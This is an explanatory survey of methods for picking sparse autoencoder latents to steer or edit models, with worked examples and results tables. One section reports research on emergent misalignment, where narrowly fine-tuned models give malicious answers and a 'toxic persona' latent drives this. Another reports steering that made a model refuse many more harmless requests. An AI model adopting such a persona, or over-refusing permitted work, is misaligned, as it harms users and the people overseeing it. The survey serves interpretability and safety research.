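# Choosing which sparse autoencoder latents to edit in order to change a model's behaviour

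## Sparse autoencoders and the steps of an edit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions track something a person can name, such as a city, a programming error or flattery. Researchers weaken or strengthen some of the directions while the model runs, hoping to make it drop or take up a subject or a bias. To do this, they must choose which directions to edit from thousands of candidates, sometimes millions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call that choice an open problem.

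### What there is to edit

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the model keeps a list of numbers called the activation vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector's path through the layers as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at one depth can affect every later layer.

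Information also flows only forward through the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at the word "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that settle the meaning come later. An edit meant for only one of the two meanings can take effect only at those later words.

No single number in the residual stream stands for a concept. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match and get the same behaviour, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. Neurons, the units inside a layer, are less arbitrary, but they mix subjects. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean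 text. Switching it off to remove the Korean may also impair the citations. Bricken and colleagues suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works if only a few of the things occur at once. On that view, the useful things to edit are directions in the activation space, which outnumber its dimensions.

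### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding such directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes m numbers from it, where m is much larger than the length of x:

f(x) = ReLU(E x + b)

E is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder turns the m numbers back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

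Each of the m units is a latent (called a "feature" in most papers). Its activation fᵢ is how strongly it fires on the token, and its decoder direction dᵢ is what it adds to the vector per unit of activation. The constant c is also learned. The full set of latents is the dictionary.

Training adjusts all of these to make a loss small over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

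The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction, and the sum of activations penalises firing, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), raising the weight λ makes activations sparser but loses information, while lowering it improves reconstruction but leaves latents harder to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the directions, without making anything sparser. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering the language in which a model writes, describes two other ways to enforce sparsity. TopK keeps only the K largest activations, and JumpReLU zeroes every activation that does not exceed a learned threshold.

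Most of the resulting latents do not closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of latents with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

But the loss has no term for human concepts or for the larger model's output. Bricken and colleagues note that they don't use a direction's downstream effects in training, and instead use them afterwards to check the latents. So a latent may fire on exactly the right texts and still have little influence on what the model writes, and a concept that someone wants to edit may not have a latent.

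Editing latents also cannot change the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses, the error term e = x − x̂. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% in the error term.

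### A small edit, worked through

Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that the activation vector has three dimensions and that two latents fire on the current token. A bridge latent has activation 3 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A weather latent has activation 2 and direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The constant c is zero and the error term is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). Then

x = 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) = (2.0, 3.5, 2.0)

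Zero-ablation sets the bridge latent's activation to zero and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = 0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) = (0.2, 1.1, 2.0)

Later layers now receive x′ in place of x. The edit removed exactly what the bridge latent contributed, but a later layer that reads along the bridge direction still gets a nonzero value, because the bridge and weather latents' directions overlap. The component along the bridge direction was 4.0 before the edit and is 1.0 after it, with 0.96 coming from the weather latent and 0.04 from the error term.

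Clamping is the general case. It fixes the activation at a chosen value α, which may be zero, very large or negative. Clamp the bridge latent at 10 and the vector becomes (6.2, 9.1, 2.0). Templeton and colleagues do this at every token and add the error term back unchanged, and Jørgensen and Hansen follow them. The whole operation then comes down to

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ

Steering, in the narrow sense, adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction, regardless of the latent's activation: x′ = x + s dᵢ. On the token above, steering with s = 7 and clamping at 10 give the same vector. On a token where the bridge latent is inactive, clamping adds 10 units and steering still adds 7. Arad and colleagues give a formula without the error term. The decoder's output replaces the vector, so the edited model also loses whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

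### From a concept to an edit

Real edits often involve many latents at once. The published procedures differ in detail, but most of them fit a skeleton of five steps.

1. Collect examples. An editor needs a target set, which contains the concept, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. For steering, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, describe the usual variant, which contrasts positive and negative outputs for one task, such as making text less toxic.
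2. Rank the latents. Each one gets a score, for instance the difference between its mean activation on the positive and on the negative examples. Other scores go by what a latent seems to mean, or by what it does to the output.
3. Prune the list. The common rule is to keep the top k. Liu and colleagues tried values of k from 100 to 1,500.
4. Choose the edit and its strength, since too weak a push changes nothing and too strong a one produces gibberish.
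5. Test the target behaviour and the side effects. Arad and colleagues count concept-related tokens in the generated text and also measure its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, has GPT-4o rate each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. It combines the ratings by a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them sinks the whole score. Neither test covers what happens on unrelated tasks, which is what a retain set is for.

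### The size of the choice

A dictionary of 16,384 latents is small compared with those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Testing each latent on its own is laborious but possible. However, the latents form 134 million pairs and about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten. Testing every set of ten would take roughly 10¹⁹ years at a billion sets a second.

Each layer needs its own dictionary, so Gemma-2 2B, an openly available Google model with 26 layers, has about 426,000 latents at this dictionary size. Arad and colleagues studied that model and the 42-layer Gemma-2 9B. Even considering latents one at a time, they sampled only 100 per layer, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200.

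Researchers score latents one at a time and select those with the highest scores. This works well only if a latent's score predicts its effect and the effects of several latents roughly add up, which they may not, because later layers are not linear. Liu and colleagues tested this method on Gemma-2 2B. They kept the 50 best-ranked latents, drew another 50 at random from the next hundred, and compared the resulting set with the top 100. Over 32 draws, some of the mixed sets steered better, so better sets seem to exist close to the top 100. It is hard to tell how much better they are, because 32 draws cover a tiny fraction of the about 10²⁹ ways to fill those 50 places, and the best of 32 noisy scores tends to look somewhat better than it is.

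### One latent that was enough

The best-known edit of this kind changed a single latent, so it needed no search over sets of latents. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that one latent in their largest dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they clamped it at ten times its highest recorded activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then made a version of the model with this latent amplified available online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when users asked this version how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when they asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

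Editing a single latent can be enough, but a given concept may not have one. Templeton and colleagues chose examples with straightforward interpretations, and they warn that these are not representative. Even for the Golden Gate Bridge, five latents topped the list for the word "Bridge" in its name. One was the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the others were for the word "bridge" in various languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Other concepts had no latent that the researchers could find. The model could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. In general, concepts that were rare in the training data were less likely to have a latent. Where latents do exist, a concept may be split among several of them, or a general latent may fail to activate on cases that a narrower one has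 absorbed.

The task was also forgiving. An editor can add a concept by finding one latent that pushes hard in the right direction, but removing a concept means dealing with every latent that carries it, and perhaps with the error term too. The bridge model also didn't need to behave normally on other subjects, because its whole appeal was that it behaved abnormally on them.

### Is selection what limits these edits?

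SAE steering has performed poorly on more demanding tests. When Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025, simple baselines steered better than SAEs, and plain prompting was far ahead. Two later papers attribute much of this poor performance to the choice of latents. Arad and colleagues discarded latents with little effect on the output and reported a two- to threefold improvement in steering. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to pick latents and came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

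It seems fairly clear from this that the earlier comparison used badly chosen latents, but less clear how far choosing better latents can raise the scores. If selection is the limit, the dictionary already contains the right set, and better ways of finding it should keep raising the scores. If the latents themselves are the limit, the gains will level off however good the search becomes. This would be the case if the concept has no latents of its own, shares them with things that must stay intact, or lies partly in the error term. Which limit applies may differ between concepts, even within the same model.

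## Ranking latents by when they activate

The easiest way to rank latents is to run the model on two collections of examples and record which latents fire. If a latent fires on texts about volcanoes but not on other texts, it is an obvious candidate for an edit about volcanoes. One pass over the examples scores every latent in the dictionary, and nobody has to work out what each latent responds to. Many automatic selection procedures therefore start from activations, though they differ in what they compare and how they turn the comparison into a score.

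### Three scores from the same activations

Let aᵢ(T) be the average activation of latent i on the target set T, and aᵢ(R) its average on the retain set R. The simplest score is the difference in means:

Dᵢ = aᵢ(T) − aᵢ(R)

Another rule ignores how strongly a latent fires and counts how often. Let pᵢ(T) be the share of tokens in T on which latent i has a nonzero activation, and pᵢ(R) the same share for R:

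discard latent i if pᵢ(R) > τ, and rank the rest by pᵢ(T)

The cut-off τ limits the damage to the retain set, because zeroing a latent directly changes only the tokens where it was active. Zeroing k latents can therefore directly change at most a share kτ of the retain set's tokens. This makes the rule attractive for unlearning, where the editor wants to remove some knowledge, such as hazardous biology, and leave the rest alone.

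Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, compare shares of the total activation instead:

Sᵢ = aᵢ(T) / (Σⱼ aⱼ(T) + δ) − aᵢ(R) / (Σⱼ aⱼ(R) + δ)

Each sum runs over the whole dictionary, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division is meant to keep latents that fire on many concepts from dominating the ranking.

The scores can disagree. Suppose that a dictionary has only four latents, that the target texts are about volcanoes, and that the latents behave as follows (all the numbers are invented):

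| Latent | Mean on target | Mean on retain | Dᵢ | Fires on target | Fires on retain | Sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 12.0 | 9.0 | +3.0 | 90% | 88% | 0.00 |
| Place names | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 30% | 25% | 0.00 |
| Volcanoes and lava | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 8% | 0.1% | +0.10 |
| Dialogue | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 40% | 55% | −0.10 |

The punctuation latent fires most on the target set and has the largest difference in means, but it is unrelated to volcanoes. Total activation is a third higher on the target texts (20 against 15), and the punctuation latent's activation rises in proportion. It makes up 60% of the total on both sets, so its normalised score is zero and the volcano latent ranks first. The frequency rule with τ = 1% also selects the volcano latent, because no other latent passes the cut-off.

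Normalising only partly removes the advantage of latents that fire strongly, because Sᵢ is the difference between two shares, not their ratio. If the punctuation latent's share had risen from 60% to 71%, it would have outranked a latent that fires almost only on volcanoes. The frequency rule avoids this problem, but it counts weak and strong activations equally, so it may discard a good latent that fires weakly on many unrelated tokens.

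### SAeUron's removal of styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja designed their score for image generators. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Different latents matter at different steps, so SAeUron computes the scores separately for each one.

They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the makers of UnlearnCanvas, an unlearning benchmark, had fine-tuned on 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. To find where to edit, they switched off the model's cross-attention blocks (the parts where the prompt influences the image) one at a time. One block mattered most for styles and another for objects, and they trained a sparse autoencoder with 20,480 latents on each. Each autoencoder's input is a grid of 16 × 16 image patches, with one activation vector per patch.

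For each style, they computed the scores from 20 prompts and kept the latents above the 99.999th percentile, which left one latent at each step. For each object, they used 80 prompts and tuned the percentile separately, which left 1.9 latents on average. Wherever a selected latent's activation exceeds its usual level, the edit multiplies it by a negative number, which pushes the image away from the concept.

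This worked very well for styles. A classifier failed to recognise the removed style in 96.8% of images whose prompt named it, and still recognised 98.7% of the other styles and 98.1% of the objects. These three figures averaged 97.9%, against 91.2% for the best of nine rival methods. Removing objects was harder, with an average of 83.7%, second to 94.3% for SalUn, which changes the model's weights. When Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another, SAeUron also preserved the remaining styles and objects better than its rivals.

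However, the conditions were favourable because the autoencoders were trained on 81,600 prompts that covered every style and object in the benchmark. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, the method removed 99.8% of those styles but 51.0% of the rest.

The style prompts also make an unusually clean contrast because the same 20 scenes recur in every style. A bear in armour, for example, appears once as a cartoon and once as a Van Gogh, so the target set differs from the rest in little but style. Objects are harder to isolate this way because their surroundings tend to change with them. This may partly explain why the object task was harder, although the two tasks also used different blocks and autoencoders.

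### Masks and probes

Pictures of horses usually contain grass, so a score averaged over all patches can rank latents for grass highly along with latents for horses. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) keeps SAeUron's formula but computes both of its averages only over the patches that show the object. It finds these patches with a segmentation model, SAM 3.

Baker also replaced the percentile cut-off with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from the latents' activations whether a patch lies inside the outline:

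P(object) = σ(b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights w are learned. ESSI keeps the fewest top-ranked latents, up to 64, with which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all latents.

A probe can also rank the latents. Baker tested two methods for doing this, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues had published in 2023 for neurons in language models. Adaptive thresholding starts with the 64 latents that have the largest difference in means, trains a probe on them, drops those with the smallest weights and repeats. Optimal sparse probing (OSP) searches the top 50 latents for the combination of up to eight that classifies best.

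All four methods edited SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, with the same 5,120-latent dictionary. The removal score below averages the share of images in which the target object disappeared and the share in which another object survived. Leaving the model unedited scores about 0.5. Baker set the edit strength either automatically with a probe or by trying several values and checking the resulting images with a classifier.

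| Method | Removal score, automatic strength | Removal score, searched strength | Operations to select latents, per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 250 quadrillion |
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 27.8 trillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 27.8 trillion |
| OSP | 0.830 | 0.804 | 27.9 trillion |

SAeUron removed objects best, but it used about 9,000 times as much computation as ESSI. However, ESSI's score of 0.911 depends on a search for the edit strength, which takes another 30.6 quadrillion operations. With that search included, SAeUron used roughly eight times as much computation as ESSI. When Baker used the selected latents to insert objects instead, the ranking of the methods depended on how the strength was set.

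It is hard to tell from this comparison whether the mask helps, because ESSI and SAeUron also differ in how they decide the number of latents, and Baker reports no run that changes only the mask. SAeUron's lead may well come from its search, which tests sets of different sizes on generated images. For the object "human", ESSI's set scored 0.510, barely better than no edit, while SAeUron's scored 0.869 on the same dictionary.

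OSP, the method that optimises classification most directly, did worst when the edit strength was chosen by search. One explanation is that if two latents both fire on horses, a probe can detect horses using only one and give the other a weight of zero, but removing the horse requires editing both. This may not be the whole explanation, because the probe methods also drew their negative examples from the background of the same images, while ESSI's ranking used other objects.

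### Correlation with an outcome

Some behaviours have no obvious target texts. There is no collection of prompts that "contain" answering correctly, for example. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, let the model answer a set of questions, give each answer a score y, and correlate y with each latent's activation while the model writes:

rᵢ = Cov(fᵢ, y) / √(Var(fᵢ) · Var(y))

This is closer to the difference in means than it looks. If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a share q of the answers succeed, the formula becomes

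rᵢ = Dᵢ · √(q(1 − q)) / sᵢ

where Dᵢ is now the difference in means between successes and failures and sᵢ is the latent's standard deviation. The square root is the same for every latent. So the correlation ranks latents by their difference in means, measured in standard deviations, and a latent gains nothing by having large activations in general. Any outcome with a score will do. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) borrows the filter to look for latents related to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

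For longer answers, Cho and colleagues take each latent's highest activation over the generated tokens. They then steer with the best-correlated latent in every layer, at a strength equal to its mean activation on successful answers. On Gemma-2 2B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 52.2% to 55.5%. The model also refused 73.8% of harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, up from 46.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3% and varied widely between runs. Choosing latents by mutual information, a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, gave 55.0% on MMLU, so the choice of statistic made little difference there.

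In two controls on MMLU, Cho and colleagues measured 6.3% accuracy with randomly chosen latents and 6.2% with shuffled labels. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though they describe them as near chance. The model had presumably stopped producing valid answers. The controls show that steering with the wrong latents severely impairs the model, which is a weaker result than showing that correlation finds latents for knowledge.

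This ranking may partly have found latents for answering in the right format. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to reply with A, B, C or D raised its score to 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for steering, so about three quarters of the gain was possible without steering. But when Cho and colleagues removed the latents that dealt with punctuation, code and other formatting, 89% of the average gain remained. The labels can't show how much of the gain came from formatting, because answers in the wrong format and answers with the wrong content are both labelled as failures.

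The refusal result has a similar problem. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so refusing is always correct, and a latent for recognising harm looks the same as a latent for refusing anything. When Cho and colleagues tested different steering strengths, the normal strength raised refusals of safe prompts from 2.4% to 21.9% and refusals on HarmBench from 46.4% to 60.4%, although they say that refusals of harmless requests stay low.

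### Change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers another contrast: the same prompts before and after the model changed. The score is

Δᵢ = aᵢ(after) − aᵢ(before)

Because the prompts are identical, differences in topic or style between two sets of texts can't distort it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this score in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o and measured activations on 44 prompts that tend to bring out this behaviour. They averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned versions of the model and kept the 1,000 latents whose activations had grown most.

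Then they steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping the share of incoherent answers at or below 10%. Steering against the same latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest latent, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Several others relate to sarcasm.

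The ten latents' ranks by growth were 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Growth narrowed the field very well, putting all ten in the top 0.03% of the dictionary, but it was a poor guide within that group. The nine latents that grew more than the toxic persona latent did not make the final list, and keeping only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten. Any latents that control misalignment but rank below 1,000 would have gone unnoticed, because nobody steered with them.

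Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew the behaviour, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. Still, they could do part of the work without knowing what to look for. When they ranked latents by how much their activation grew on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100.

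Most latents whose activation changes have little to do with the behaviour of interest. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a manual check of the 200 latents with the largest rises and falls in several models. Most of them related to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, and latents for refusal and empathetic language had fallen. After using activation changes to narrow the pool, the researchers read the latents' descriptions to pick about 30 candidates per model for steering.

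Two snapshots are also weak evidence of a trend. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on a graded series of question-and-answer sets, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the facts were new to the model. The models got worse at recalling what they had known before as the share of new facts rose. Llama's accuracy, for instance, was 33.3% after training on familiar facts only and 17.8% after training on new facts only.

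MoRFI looks for latents whose average activation rises or falls steadily along the series:

1. It draws 1,000 random resamples of the evaluation questions and computes each latent's mean activation for each of the seven mixtures, averaged over six lengths of training.
2. In each resample, it applies two tests for a steady trend, Spearman's rank correlation and the Mann–Kendall test, and requires both to be significant at the 5% level.
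3. It ranks the latents that pass by their total change and keeps those that make the top 1,000 in every resample.

Between 160 and 713 latents remained for each model and direction of change, or 0.5 to 2.2% of the dictionary. Only the questions were resampled, not the fine-tuning runs, so a chance trend across the seven mixtures could appear in all 1,000 resamples. Averaging over six separately trained versions makes this less likely.

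Dimakopoulos and colleagues then took the models trained only on new facts and steered them with one latent at a time. The best single latent raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, Gemma's from 19.1% to 22.7% and Mistral's from 15.7% to 21.9%. These gains closed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap with the models trained on familiar facts. On average, the gains held on questions that were not used to select the latents.

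Ranking latents by the plain difference in means between the two ends of the series gives lists that share only 18 to 41% of their latents with MoRFI lists of equal length. Dimakopoulos and colleagues also steered with high-ranking latents that MoRFI had rejected, and only 11% of these helped Llama, 24% Gemma and 33% Mistral. MoRFI's best latent beat the best rejected one in 11 of 12 comparisons, but these comparisons favour MoRFI because its best latents had already been selected by their steering results. A fairer test would steer with the top 40 latents from each list before any such selection. It is more telling that 5 of MoRFI's 12 best latents were missing from the difference-in-means lists, though those lists did include the other 7.

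### Where activation rankings go wrong

Flaws in the examples affect all of these scores. Suppose the volcano texts in the invented example came from an encyclopaedia and the other texts from novels. A latent for citation marks would then fire often on the target set and almost never on the retain set, and each of the three scores could rank it above the volcano latent. Adding more examples from the same two sources would make this mistake more consistent, not correct it.

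With too few examples, some latents will also correlate strongly with the outcome by chance. Cho and colleagues selected their refusal latents from 108 examples. With that many examples, the largest correlation in a layer of 16,000 independent latents unrelated to the outcome would still be close to 0.4. With 4,000 examples it would be about 0.06. This calculation is rough, because real latents are neither independent nor normally distributed, but it fits Cho and colleagues' finding that selection became stable at around 4,000 examples. Procedures that control the rate of false discoveries address these chance correlations, but they don't correct confounding like that in the encyclopaedia example.

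Selecting latents on a large set of examples from the target task does not always find the best latents for that task. On Gemma-2 2B, latents that Cho and colleagues selected on MMLU raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, from 14.0% to 19.7%. Latents selected on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 17.6%.

A latent may also fire together with a concept without doing anything to produce it, so activations alone cannot determine what an edit will do. Cho and colleagues found latents that were more active when the model answered wrongly, and suppressed them in every layer. If those latents had caused the mistakes, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from 14.0% to 0.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 75.4% to 12.2% on one part of BBQ, a test of social bias. Activations can even suggest the wrong direction for an edit. Dimakopoulos and colleagues found that Llama's best latent had become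 less active as the share of new facts grew, which suggests turning it back up, but the large gain came from pushing it down further.

Finally, a ranking does not determine how many latents to edit. The number that SAeUron's percentiles leave depends on the size of the dictionary. The 99.99th percentile leaves about two latents out of 20,480, but in the 5,120-latent dictionary that Baker used, every percentile in SAeUron's published code left only one. Baker therefore had to run SAeUron with eight numbers of latents and seven strengths for each object, and used a classifier to judge the generated images. Almost all of the 250 quadrillion operations went into that search.

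## Choosing latents by their meaning, with human or automatic labels

Selecting latents by activation score can pick one for citation marks when the editor wants one about volcanoes. A person who reads a dozen passages on which each latent fires would probably notice the difference. Editors can also choose latents by interpretation alone, for instance by searching a list of labels for "volcano", and then they don't need a target set. However, a person or a model has to interpret every candidate, and a plausible interpretation may still poorly predict the edit's effect.

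In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked machine-learning researchers to interpret latents of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. For each latent, the raters saw the tokens on which it fired most strongly, the tokens whose probability changed most when it was ablated, and some passages with its activations shaded. They described the latent and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8, against 32.6 for random neurons, and the latents that mattered most to a classifier of professions averaged 81.5. The raters often named a subject, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. An editor who trusted such a label could ablate a latent for plurals while trying to remove politics.

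### How a language model labels a latent

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and researchers have since applied the same method to latents. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call it MaxAct. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record every latent's activations.
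2. For each latent, pick the passages with the highest activations, and perhaps a few from lower in the range.
3. Give these passages to another language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.

A score then measures how well the description predicts when the latent fires. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues used, a model guesses the activations from the description alone, and the score compares its guesses with the real values. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead give the description to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five neutral ones. The description passes if

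m̄(activating) > m̄(neutral)

where m is the latent's highest activation in a sentence and the bar marks the average over the five sentences. This is a lenient test. If the latent fires weakly on one of the five activating sentences and on none of the neutral ones, the description passes, although it was wrong about the other four. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify.

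The first step covers every latent in the dictionary at once, although latents for rare things need a lot of text. The work in the later steps grows with the number of latents. A dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 16,384 descriptions, and the test adds 163,840 sentences, which one model writes and another processes. The test would need about 4.3 million sentences for dictionaries of this size at every layer of Gemma-2 2B, and 340 million for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

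Editors can avoid much of this work. Neuronpedia, a public repository, offers ready-made descriptions of latents for several open models, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used. Editors can also shorten the list with a less demanding method and interpret only the latents that remain.

### SHIFT and its 67 latents

SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) takes that second route. Marks and colleagues designed it to stop a classifier from relying on something irrelevant to its task. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. As a worst case, they trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the labels couldn't determine which of the two the classifier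 should learn.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier got 61.9% of the professions right, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases. In the worst of the four groups, it was right only 24.4% of the time.

SHIFT repairs such a classifier in four steps:

1. List the latents with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's accuracy, using attribution, a gradient-based estimate. Marks and colleagues had dictionaries for the token embeddings and for three places in each of Pythia's six layers, about 620,000 latents in total. Of these, 67 passed their threshold.
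2. Inspect each latent on the list and mark those unrelated to the task. Marks and colleagues marked 55. One of these fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". Among the 12 they kept was a latent for nursing words such as "RN".
3. Zero-ablate the marked latents.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies.

They later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, where they marked 43 of the 46 latents on the list. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. "Worst" is the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

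| Method | Pythia, profession | Pythia, worst | Gemma, profession | Gemma, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Ablating random latents | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Ablating latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
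| Ablating neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining is also a severe test of the ablation, because using gender would help the classifier on the biased biographies just as it did before. If the edited activations had still carried gender in an easily usable form, the bias would have come back, but the retrained classifiers' answers matched gender in 52.0% of cases for Pythia and 52.4% for Gemma, where 50% is ideal.

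On Gemma, the ablation alone worked much less well. Concept bottleneck probing, which gives the classifier only a text's similarity to 20 keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure", did far better than the ablation until the probe was retrained. The ablation had apparently also removed or distorted information about professions, and the retrained probe learned to use what remained.

Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Using the balanced labels to help choose neurons worked less well than SHIFT. On Gemma, this lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group, because the neurons most involved in recognising gender were also useful for recognising professions.

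The random control is weak because many latents in these dictionaries rarely fire, so most of a random set would do little in any classifier. It shows that ablating any 55 latents is not enough to remove the bias, but it can't separate the effect of the human judgement from that of the attribution that produced the list. The human judges' contribution was to spare 12 of the 67 latents in Pythia and three in Gemma. A stricter control for Pythia would ablate 55 latents drawn at random from the 67. Any such draw shares at least 43 latents with the human selection, so it might do fairly well.

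The judges also knew what to look for, since Marks and colleagues had built the biased training set themselves. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that people can use without knowing the unwanted signal in advance. Judges who had not been told about gender would have tested that claim better.

### Would deleting a few words do as well?

Critics repeated the Pythia experiment and argued that the task was too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. Ten of the 55 ablated latents came from the dictionary for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. At that point the vector for "she" is the same in every sentence, so a latent can respond only to which token is present. Ablating these ten latents alone gave 85.6% accuracy on professions and 72.3% in the worst group, not far below the 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the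 other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

The critics also tried a method that uses no latents. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a probe on Pythia's layer 1. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The choice of layer helped, because deleting the words gave 86.5% accuracy at layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used. Consistent with the criticism, Marks and colleagues themselves note that many of the latents on their list simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

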